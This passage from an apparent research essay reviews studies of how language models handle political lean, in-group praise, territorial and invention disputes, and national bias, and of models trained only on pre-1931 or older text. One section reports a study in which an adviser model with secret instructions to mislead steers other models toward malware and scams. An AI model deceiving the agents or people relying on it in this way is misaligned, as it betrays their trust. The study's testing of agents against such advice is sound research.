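However, the two kinds of model did slightly different tasks. The researchers read the base models' answer probabilities, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages because this method suited those models better. The prompts also described the population that the model should simulate. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts other people's answers, not what it says by default.

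### Where a political lean comes from

Many studies find that post-trained models lean left. For example, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties. The models' answers were closer to those of left-leaning parties, and the larger models leaned left most strongly.

Skewed training text could explain this without any judgement by the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the data behind three open models. The pretraining data had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two post-training datasets, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3. The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' own and found an average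 correlation of 0.88, which was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3.

This supports the skewed-text explanation but doesn't establish frequency matching. Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation doesn't show causation. The correlation would also be just as high if a model expressed every stance at half the strength found in its data.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then post-trained three base models on data in which one group supplied anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers. Under all five training procedures, the models exaggerated the share of whichever group had supplied most of the answers, whether the researchers counted only the most probable answers or used the full probabilities. On questions that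 the training data had not covered, the models moved in the same direction, but less far.

This is close to a direct test of frequency matching, and the models failed it by leaning too far towards the majority. The loss formula alone would not explain this, since one of the procedures was supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses the same loss as pretraining. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to the proportions in the data. There was no sign that reasoning helped them notice the disagreement and doubt both sides, but this would have been hard to detect, because every training answer took one side and the researchers' score ignores answers that match neither.

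According to *Value Drifts* (2025), training on sample replies sets most of a model's values, and later standard training on people's preferences changes them little. A model's slant can also spread through data that contains no explicit opinions. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a slanted model's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, the small models picked up its slant.

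*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), a position paper, attributes models' left lean to the goals of post-training. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that English-language text skews liberal, and that academics and other experts tend to agree with progressive views on some issues. If the second suggestion is right, a model might lean left partly because it gives more weight to better-informed writers.

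### Training for truth alone

That possibility would be easier to assess if researchers could train a model to prefer true statements without showing it political content. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried this with reward models, which score replies during post-training. They fine-tuned three sizes of the base model Pythia on each of four collections of true and false statements, which covered everyday facts, science, subjects from Wikipedia and questions that invite false answers. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

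The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size. The gap also depended on the topic. In the researchers' statistical model, right-leaning statements scored 0.23 points lower on labour unions, but 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 points higher on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements merely resembled left-leaning ones in style by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. This model showed a similar lean for the everyday facts, which language models had written, but no clear match for the other collections. The researchers do not settle what causes the lean.

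On climate change, left-leaning statements may be closer to the scientific evidence, and the reward models may have learned this. But many of the political statements say what governments should do, which facts alone can't settle. The lean could also come from Pythia's pretraining data, where Ceron and colleagues found the ratio of 2.55. If the careful, factual writers in that data also tended to lean left, training on facts could make a model favour their politics too, as the persona account of truthfulness would predict. Retraining the reward models with the true and false labels swapped would help narrow down the cause. The lean should reverse if it depended on an association with truth, and remain if it was already in Pythia.

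None of these explanations involves a meta-level correction. A model that had learned to treat partisan claims as less reliable would give both statements in a pair lower scores, and comparing left with right can't detect an equal drop in both.

### What a match or a mismatch means

Suppose pollsters ask equal numbers of respondents from each of the ten peoples which people is the best, and everyone names their own. Each people then gets 10% of the answers. If 55% of the boasts in the training text again come from A and 5% from each of the others, a model that matched those frequencies would be at a distance of ½ × (0.45 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.45 from the survey. A researcher might conclude that post-training had biased it towards A. A model that had made the meta-level correction would give each people 10% and match the survey exactly, so it would appear to copy public opinion faithfully.

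Real surveys are even harder to interpret. Many of their questions ask what people value or prefer, and people can disagree about that without making claims that cannot all be true. The format also gives models little opportunity to express doubt. Santurkar and colleagues excluded refusals from their main comparison, and the models rarely refused anyway.

A tester could learn more by asking a model to estimate what percentage of writers call each people the best, and then to give its own probability that each people is the best. Asking for percentages keeps the model from reducing its view to a single answer. If the estimates matched how often writers make each claim and the probabilities did not, the model would be distinguishing how common a claim is from how likely it is to be true. However, the probabilities could still reflect a correction the model is repeating from its training text.

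## What models say about nations and groups

Opinion surveys seldom ask people to rank their own group against others. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for something closer to boasting in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, where they had models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". They collected 1,000 sentences of each kind from every model and used a separate classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative. They then tested whether "We are" sentences were more often positive and "They are" sentences more often negative.

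Across the 56 models that could continue the bare opening words, the odds of a sentence being positive were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of it being negative were 115% higher for "They are" than for "We are". If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, 93% higher odds would mean that about 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

| Who wrote the sentences | "We are" more likely to be positive | "They are" more likely to be negative |
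|---|---|---|
| People, in four collections of web text | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models | 93% | 115% |
| Models, in real conversations with users | 80% | 57% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) reported 69% in the preprint and 70% in the journal version, but the main results are otherwise the same. The journal version covers 77 models, including some that could only be tested with a longer prompt.

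On average the models exaggerated the pattern in web text, but most did not differ significantly from it. This is roughly what we would expect from frequency matching. The researchers' usual sampling method drops the least likely words at each step, which could exaggerate common patterns. Text from larger models favoured "us" at least as much as text from smaller ones and was very slightly more hostile to "them".

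Post-training weakened the pattern. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to "them" than their base versions, though their preference for "us" was not significantly weaker. Models trained on people's preferences between replies tended to show less of both biases, but they also got the longer prompt, which may account for part of the difference.

The partisan tweets came from American Republicans and Democrats, and each model learned from only one party's tweets. To find the cause of the increase, Hu and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 on filtered tweets. Removing all the positive sentences about "we" and all the negative sentences about "they" brought both biases down to about their original level or lower. Removing half of these sentences made little difference, although removing half of the positive ones should halve the odds of a positive sentence. The training text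 clearly causes the bias, but the bias did not exactly match the proportions in the text.

Sentences of this kind are only a proxy for group-superiority claims. For example, one model continued "We are" by describing talented young people on their way up. The sentence counts as favouring the in-group, but it doesn't contradict anything other groups say about themselves. The word "we" also makes the model speak in character, so the test can't detect a meta-level correction in the model's default voice.

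*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) extends the method to Chinese models and 240 named social groups. It reports that the biases persist in real conversations and may be stronger there. Naming the groups makes the sentences more like real boasts, but the model is still writing as a member of a group.

### Whose land is it?

Two countries that each claim sole ownership of an island can't both be right. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, make this point about territorial disputes, "where differing claims necessarily invalidate others". Their dataset, BorderLines, contains questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. Texts in different languages may well disagree about a territory, as Spanish and Arabic texts may about Ceuta, a Spanish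 city that Morocco claims.

For the 161 territories that one country controls, the researchers recorded how often a model named that country when asked in its own language (c) and in its rivals' languages (r). They then calculated

bias = 100 × (c − r) / r

A model that gives the same answers in every language scores zero.

| Model and prompt | Controlling country named, own language | Controlling country named, rivals' languages | Bias |
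|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B, base model | 71.6% | 36.9% | 94.2 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B, trained to follow instructions | 67.1% | 48.9% | 37.1 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| GPT-4 answering "as a UN peacekeeper" | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 answering as a citizen of a claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8 |

BLOOM's training data contained the rival claims, but the model mostly gave whichever one matched the language of the question. BLOOMZ looks much better, but random guessing would also score zero, and BLOOMZ was less accurate than BLOOM in English (50.3% against 58.4%). Some of the improvement may therefore be noise.

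GPT-4's answers on Crimea varied with the language of the prompt and the role it was given. With the ordinary prompt, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, though in Russian it added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. In the role of a peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. The role did not always make the answers agree. On the Golan Heights, GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic with the ordinary prompt, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Syria" in Arabic.

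The prompt required GPT-4 to pick one country every time, so it could not leave the question open. A perfect score would also be ambiguous, because a model that always picked the country with the most text would give the same answer in every language.

In a follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), Li, Luo and colleagues added Wikipedia passages about each dispute to the prompt. In Command-R, a model built to work with such passages, the bias fell from 28.7 to 12.2 with passages in the language of the question, and to 5.9 with passages in several languages. The share of matching answers across languages rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. So a model that had not reconciled the rival accounts in training answered more consistently when the prompt included several of them. But Wikipedia requires its articles to be neutral, and some of the passages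 may simply have described the dispute. The researchers also found that models could interpret the same passage differently, in line with their existing biases.

### Who invented the radio?

In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues, in *Same question, different history*, tested eleven models newer than GPT-4 and BLOOM, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 21 disputes about inventions and discoveries. For example, Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. The researchers asked about each dispute in twelve languages, gave no other instructions and left the models free to say that the matter was unsettled.

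Of 75,896 answers, 60.5% left open who deserved the credit. Another 34.9% named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and only 4.6% gave one name as settled fact. Two language models classified the answers. They agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer acknowledged any dispute, but only 79% of the time on the full three-way classification, so the 60.5% figure is less certain than the 4.6% figure.

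The language of the question still affected which inventors the answers named. Popov appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian and 48% of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared in 98% of the answers in Chinese and 79% of the others. The Wright brothers appeared in almost every answer in every language. Overall, the odds that an answer named a claimant were about 80% higher when the question was in the language associated with that person. Guey and colleagues point out that naming Popov is not the same as endorsing him. A Russian reader may also be glad to hear about him.

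The researchers also counted the honours each country gives its inventor, such as banknotes, statues or a national holiday. Popov had all eight on their list. Language had a larger effect for inventors with more honours. A reader who discounted national self-praise would not be swayed in this way. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer with none of these honours, also appeared more often in Korean, so official celebration can't be the whole explanation.

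The many answers that call the credit open may not reflect a meta-level correction, because their share varied a lot between disputes. For calculus, 99% of answers presented the credit as open and none gave a single name. For insulin, 40.9% presented it as open and 23.6% gave a single name. A general rule of doubting national claims should apply to both disputes, but the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over calculus is a standard story in the history of science, while the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu's claim to insulin is much less famous. The evidence behind the claims also differs, which may explain some of the gap, but the pattern fits models that repeat what they have read about each dispute.

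Inventions are also a less strict test than territory, because two people can invent the same thing independently, so a model that says the credit is shared may be correct.

When the question named two rivals, as in "Who invented X, A or B?", the share of answers that gave a single name as settled fact fell from 11.2% to 3.1%. Naming both rivals helps, but an answer can mention B simply because the question did.

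### Do models take their own country's side?

Language models learn from texts written in many countries, but each model comes from a company based in one country. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on four policy areas. DeepSeek, from China, rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Mistral, from France, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Among countries and international bodies, DeepSeek gave its best scores to Taiwan and Japan.

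DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably when the researchers asked in Chinese. The study suggests that Western news coverage in the training data shifts the model's ratings in one direction and that its developer's restrictions may shift them in the other.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had models vote on United Nations resolutions. These included 2,104 that the United States had opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of them, Gemini 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 65.2%, although all three come from American companies. DeepSeek supported only 36.1% and opposed 47.4%.

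This rules out simple loyalty to the developer's country, but it isn't evidence of a meta-level correction. UN resolutions often endorse broad aims such as human rights or ending poverty, and a model can support that language without weighing either side's claims. The study also notes that the models' position on some of the resolutions matched that of a large majority of member states.

### Giving a model a nationality

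If a model has learned that people favour their own country, it should be able to apply this to any nationality. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) told four models to answer as a citizen of each of 193 countries, then asked which nation came to mind for each of 516 adjectives, such as "brutal".

When assigned a country, the models named it and its region more often. In the four cases the researchers examined closely, the American, Russian, Indian and Chinese characters all associated their own country mostly with positive adjectives. The American character was harshest on Russia, the Russian one on Ukraine and the Indian one on Pakistan. The models had thus learned which countries each nationality praises or dislikes, and the loss formula rewards learning this.

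The characters disagreed less than real patriots would. Averaged over all the nationalities, every model named Western countries most often and linked them mainly with positive adjectives. (The group follows a UN classification that also includes countries such as the United States and Australia.) After the researchers balanced the numbers of positive and negative adjectives, 53% to 63% of the mentions of Western countries were for positive ones, compared with 30% to 44% for Eastern Europe. A ranking that persists whichever nationality the model adopts probably comes from the training text as a whole, a large share of which is by Western writers.

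GPT-4o sometimes refused to name a country, but almost only when the adjective was negative. These refusals look more like a rule against insults than a learned doubt about claims of superiority. A model with that doubt would refuse to name the bravest nation about as often as the most brutal one.

### What models choose

A chatbot that declines to rank nations may still treat them differently when it has to choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) studied how models trade off the lives of people from different countries. For each country X, it fitted the model's valuation of N lives to the curve

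U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b can differ between countries. To find an exchange rate, one looks for the numbers of lives in two countries that give the same U. By this measure GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

If that result is sound, nationality affects GPT-4o's choices. The order is also hard to attribute to American boasting, given how much English text such models read. Writing about poverty and disasters may associate saving lives with poorer countries, so that the choices partly reflect need. Alternatively, post-training against prejudice may have overcorrected. The ranking alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

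The exchange rates can also mislead, because small differences in b can produce huge ratios. If a is the same for two countries and b is 0.7 higher for the second, one life in the second country is worth e^(0.7/a) lives in the first. That is about 2 lives when a = 1, but about 1,100 when a = 0.1. When the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is small, so a slight preference for one country's name can look like an extreme view about the value of its people.

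Even a reliable ranking would be weak evidence of superiority claims in the strict sense, because someone can believe that all nations are equally good and still send aid to one of them first. The meta-level correction would not settle how a model should distribute help.

### Judging a speaker who has something to gain

A model that has not learned in training to discount boasts might still discount them when it sees who is speaking. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 open models accepted false statements phrased in 19 styles. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" had little influence. The same claim had more influence when it was attributed to the World Factbook or phrased as a command, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less easily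 swayed.

Models may therefore discount "The people of A believe they are the best" more than "According to the National Academy of A, A's people are the best". An ideal reader would treat the two much alike, since the academy has the same reason to flatter A. The experiment also used questions that the models could already answer, such as what the capital of France is. They have no such knowledge to rely on when asked which people is the best.

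None of these speakers stood to gain from being believed. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that did look at speakers' incentives. Models could adjust for a speaker's motives very well in controlled settings, but did worse with more realistic material such as online advertising.

Robinson and colleagues tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the code that fixed a security flaw. Another model sent them suggestions, and in some runs it had secret instructions to mislead them. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Misleading advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average.

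The models could often identify bad advice. When asked to score suggestions from −1 to 1, they gave harmful ones negative scores on average and helpful ones positive scores. The researchers then added a program that used these scores and Bayes' rule to update the model's trust in the adviser. With this program, the models recovered roughly their original performance.

A model can make a sensible judgement when asked but fail to use it when it acts. The same could happen with boasts. A chatbot that says every nation thinks itself the best might still recommend nation A's schools because A's brochures praise them. However, there were only 24 tasks, and the advisers were trying to deceive rather than expressing pride. The models also had to work out the advisers' motives, while a patriot's motives are usually obvious.

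### Balance by instruction

In post-training, developers can write the balanced answer themselves. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of open models designed for Arabic, includes some of the instructions its developers used to generate training replies. These call for balance in geopolitical disputes, warn against ethnic and regional stereotypes, and require the model to refuse if it can't answer safely and accurately. They also require it to present "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" fairly and to emphasize sovereignty.

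A model trained on such replies may decline to say which of two countries is right without having compared their claims. It would then be reciting a correction it learned from the developers' sample replies instead of from Herodotus or Sumner. The instructions also show that a developer can ask for both balance and respect towards a country's own claims.

Restrictions can also affect an answer without appearing in it. When DeepSeek rated Xi in the home-country study, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answers did not. The reasoning doesn't show whether the model learned this caution from explicit rules or from examples.

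The evidence on base models suggests that post-training is one source of balance. The base models that Hu and colleagues tested mostly favoured "us" about as strongly as web text does, and BLOOM's answers about territory depended heavily on the language of the question. But neither test included a neutrally worded question about whether rival claims could all be true. Guey and colleagues tested only finished assistants, which often left open who deserved credit for an invention. Their results don't show how many of those answers the same models would have given before post-training, when they could already draw on encyclopedia articles that describe the disputes.

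## Models trained only on historical text

A chatbot that gives a balanced answer about rival nations may be reciting replies that its developers wrote, or the many modern books and articles that call national superiority a prejudice. Training a model only on text written before a chosen historical date would remove most of this material. Such a vintage model would also learn from a great deal of text in which people openly claimed that their own nation, race or faith was the best. If it discounted those claims anyway, recitation would be a less likely explanation.

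### A model from 1930 and its twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin is a much better comparison than a commercial chatbot, which would differ from talkie in size and post-training as well as in the age of its text.

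The twin scored higher on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the pair on questions whose answers come from English texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a date and a kind of writer. A model is scored as right if it gives the period answer a higher probability than answers that are false, anachronistic or from another point of view.

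| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing to a brief | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, base model | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, which is a real dispute over national credit. The Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu credits Indians in a 1922 history and points out that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's famous minute on the subject. The colonial government credits Macaulay in an 1882 report. Basu's answer counts as correct because the question names him as the writer, and the colonial answer counts as wrong. A model can therefore succeed by matching each account to its side, without determining which account is true.

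*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the other large vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Its text stops just before the First World War, while talkie's continues past it. During the war, British and American writers had good reason to attack German claims of superiority while keeping their own, so talkie may have learned to doubt one nation's boasts more than another's. This is a guess, but a later cutoff may change the kind of text a model learns from as well as the amount.

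### Prejudice in Polish newspapers

There is little evidence about how vintage models treat groups, and most of it concerns hostility rather than boasting. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The one with 107 million parameters continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office.

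The model with 349 million parameters instead imitated a population report, with confused figures. It gave Galicia about 700,000 foreign Jews, then wrote that the whole province had once had 82,000 Jews, with 30% of them in the east and 11% in the west. These are single samples, one from each model, and the prompt had already named the topic. The larger model continued the opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" with the news that a lieutenant-colonel's widow had given birth to a son in London.

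Kocur also generated 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts with the larger model. Of these, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for the rest, about 1.2% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Five modern language models classified an earlier version of the set, but the share they labelled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, which was too wide to narrow the estimate.

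These numbers don't test frequency matching, because Kocur did not measure how often the Polish press was prejudiced. Also, insulting one group does not mean claiming that another is the best of all.

### Empire and progress

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, then mapped how it represents fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire. "Progress" was close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". On a similar map of BERT, a modern model, the word was close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

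The map is weak evidence. It was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two, and the results can change noticeably with the settings. The two models differ in design as well as in the age of their text. Parliamentary and legal records make up 37% of the old documents, so the map may partly reflect what Parliament discussed. Even a well-established association between "conquest" and "progress" would not show that the model treats conquest as progress, because a critic of empire who denied that claim would also use the two words together.

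### Twelve moral verdicts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested talkie's judgements directly by turning 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. For each sentence they sampled 25 completions, plus one that always used the most probable next word. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite judgements on ten of the 12 questions. Talkie described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

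The result of ten out of 12 probably overstates the general difference, because the researchers wanted contested topics and drew four of the questions from a pool chosen partly for large changes in public opinion. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial samples, so they restricted its answers to two options. The paper describes talkie inconsistently, calling the deployed version instruction-tuned in one place and saying in another that the model has no instruction tuning.

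None of the 12 questions involves ranking nations, but the conversations that 121 participants had with talkie are more relevant. Participants often noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by a different standard. This resembles the earlier worry that a model could repeat a general remark about boasting and still favour people A when asked about them. The evidence is one researcher's reading of the conversations, with no count of how often this happened. Talkie may also have been reciting the principle of equality, which was already an old idea by 1930.

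### The comparison still to make

None of these experiments involved asking a vintage model whether rival nations' claims can all be true, or comparing talkie with its twin on claims about groups. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the twin in a follow-up, but their question is about how people see the past.

A suitable test could use an invented people, so that neither base model already has facts about them. The tester would show both models a passage in which a member of that people calls them the best in the world and gives the date of a flood, followed by the opening of an encyclopedia article. The tester would then measure how much the passage raises the probability that the article repeats each statement.

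If the twin carried over the flood date but discounted the boast, while talkie accepted both, the twin's discounting would likely come from modern commentary. If both models discounted the boast, talkie might have learned to do so from conflicting claims or from older critics. If talkie carried over neither statement, it would be too weak for the test. Comparing only how warmly the models write about "us" would be less informative, since modern base models already favour "us" about as strongly as web text does.

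### Later text in old books

A vintage model can learn about later events if newer text leaks into its training corpus. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked whether a second world war was coming, this version answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model's answers can therefore fail to reflect information that leaked into its training text.

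Leaks often come from new editions, such as a 1925 book with a 1960 preface. Leaks from prefaces are especially bad for studying superiority claims, because a modern editor introducing a patriotic history is likely to warn readers about its prejudices, and the cutoff was supposed to remove such corrections.

Filters that look for modern words would miss many such warnings, such as "every nation thinks itself the best". Kocur's filters removed every document containing the word "hitler", but Kocur acknowledges that later text without modern vocabulary or dates can get through. Checks of one source, a library of transcribed literature, found known or possible later text that made up 0.04% to 0.38% of the whole corpus, or roughly one to twelve million of its 3.1 billion words.

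Old Chinese texts are harder still, because the digital collections give no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated books by the dynasty named in their opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. After rebuilding the corpus, Liu checked it for later text using signs that the cleaning had not relied on. The check still found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

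Liu then tested the trained model by measuring how well it predicted accounts of events from different years. It did relatively worse on events after 1840, as it should, but none of the tests revealed the contamination Liu already knew about. Levine et al. and Luo et al. use similar measures. These can show that a cutoff broadly worked, but they are unlikely to detect a few thousand sentences of modern commentary.

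### Modern teachers

Turning a vintage base model into a chatbot also brings in modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the better ones, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

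Levine and colleagues accept that this training stage shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After it, the smaller version wrote in listicles. If Claude, the judge, also preferred balanced answers about nations, even slightly, talkie could have learned the balance from Claude.

Luo and colleagues took more care over the wording. Every answer in their instruction data may use only words from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of function words. But Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 instructions to fit these answers, and a modern model helped decide which pairs to keep. A modern preference for even-handed answers could still influence which pairs were kept, since old books contain all the words such answers need.

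Testing the base models avoids this problem. It also avoids a loss of accuracy, since post-training reduced talkie's accuracy on knowledge and inference in *Chronologic* from 44.0% to 25.1%. However, a base model's default voice depends heavily on the kind of document it seems to be continuing.

### Weak models and damaged pages

A vintage model may accept every boast because it is too weak to detect that they conflict. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly and talkie 55.8%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 50.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 77.4%. Some questions assume science from after the vintage models' training text was written, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

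Model size may matter particularly for learning which sources are reliable. In the experiment with two meaningless tags, models began to noticeably favour the reliable source at about a billion parameters. Kocur's largest model has about a third as many.

Transcription errors make training on scanned historical text less efficient. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Kocur checked 20 passages by hand and could not repair nine of them, in some cases because the software had interleaved lines from two newspaper columns.

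That kind of damage could affect boasts more than most statements. To learn that people praise their own group, a model has to connect the praise with the speaker, and it can't do that if half of a patriotic speech ends up inside a shipping notice.

### Too few libraries

The ten libraries contradict each other because ten different peoples wrote them, but the large vintage models draw mainly on one language. Levine and colleagues limited talkie mostly to English because they are native speakers and wanted to check the data themselves. They plan to add other languages. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard library books.

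English text does contain some national rivalry. Britons and Americans wrote about each other, and Underwood and colleagues found suitable English books published in Bombay, Dublin, Peking and Tokyo. But a French or German claim to be the leading nation probably often appears only where an English writer reports it, perhaps to mock it. A model trained on such text could favor Britain because British writers made most of the claims, or discount foreign claims because British writers doubted them.

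The existing models in English, Polish and Classical Chinese are each trained on something closer to a single written tradition. They could serve as controls for a vintage model trained on many languages, if researchers matched the models' size and the quality of their training text.

### Critics in the old text

Even with a clean cutoff, the corpus can include writers who criticised national vanity in their own time. Sumner's 1906 book falls within the period covered by both talkie and TypewriterLM. Moving the cutoff back to 1875 would exclude the book but also shrink the corpus, which would still include Herodotus.

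A more direct solution would be to find and remove critics' remarks about national vanity from the Polish corpus, then retrain the model to see whether it still discounts boasts. Researchers could do this because Kocur has published the full corpus and the training code, and the largest model cost only about $67 to train. But at 349 million parameters, the model may not discount boasts even when those remarks are in its training data.
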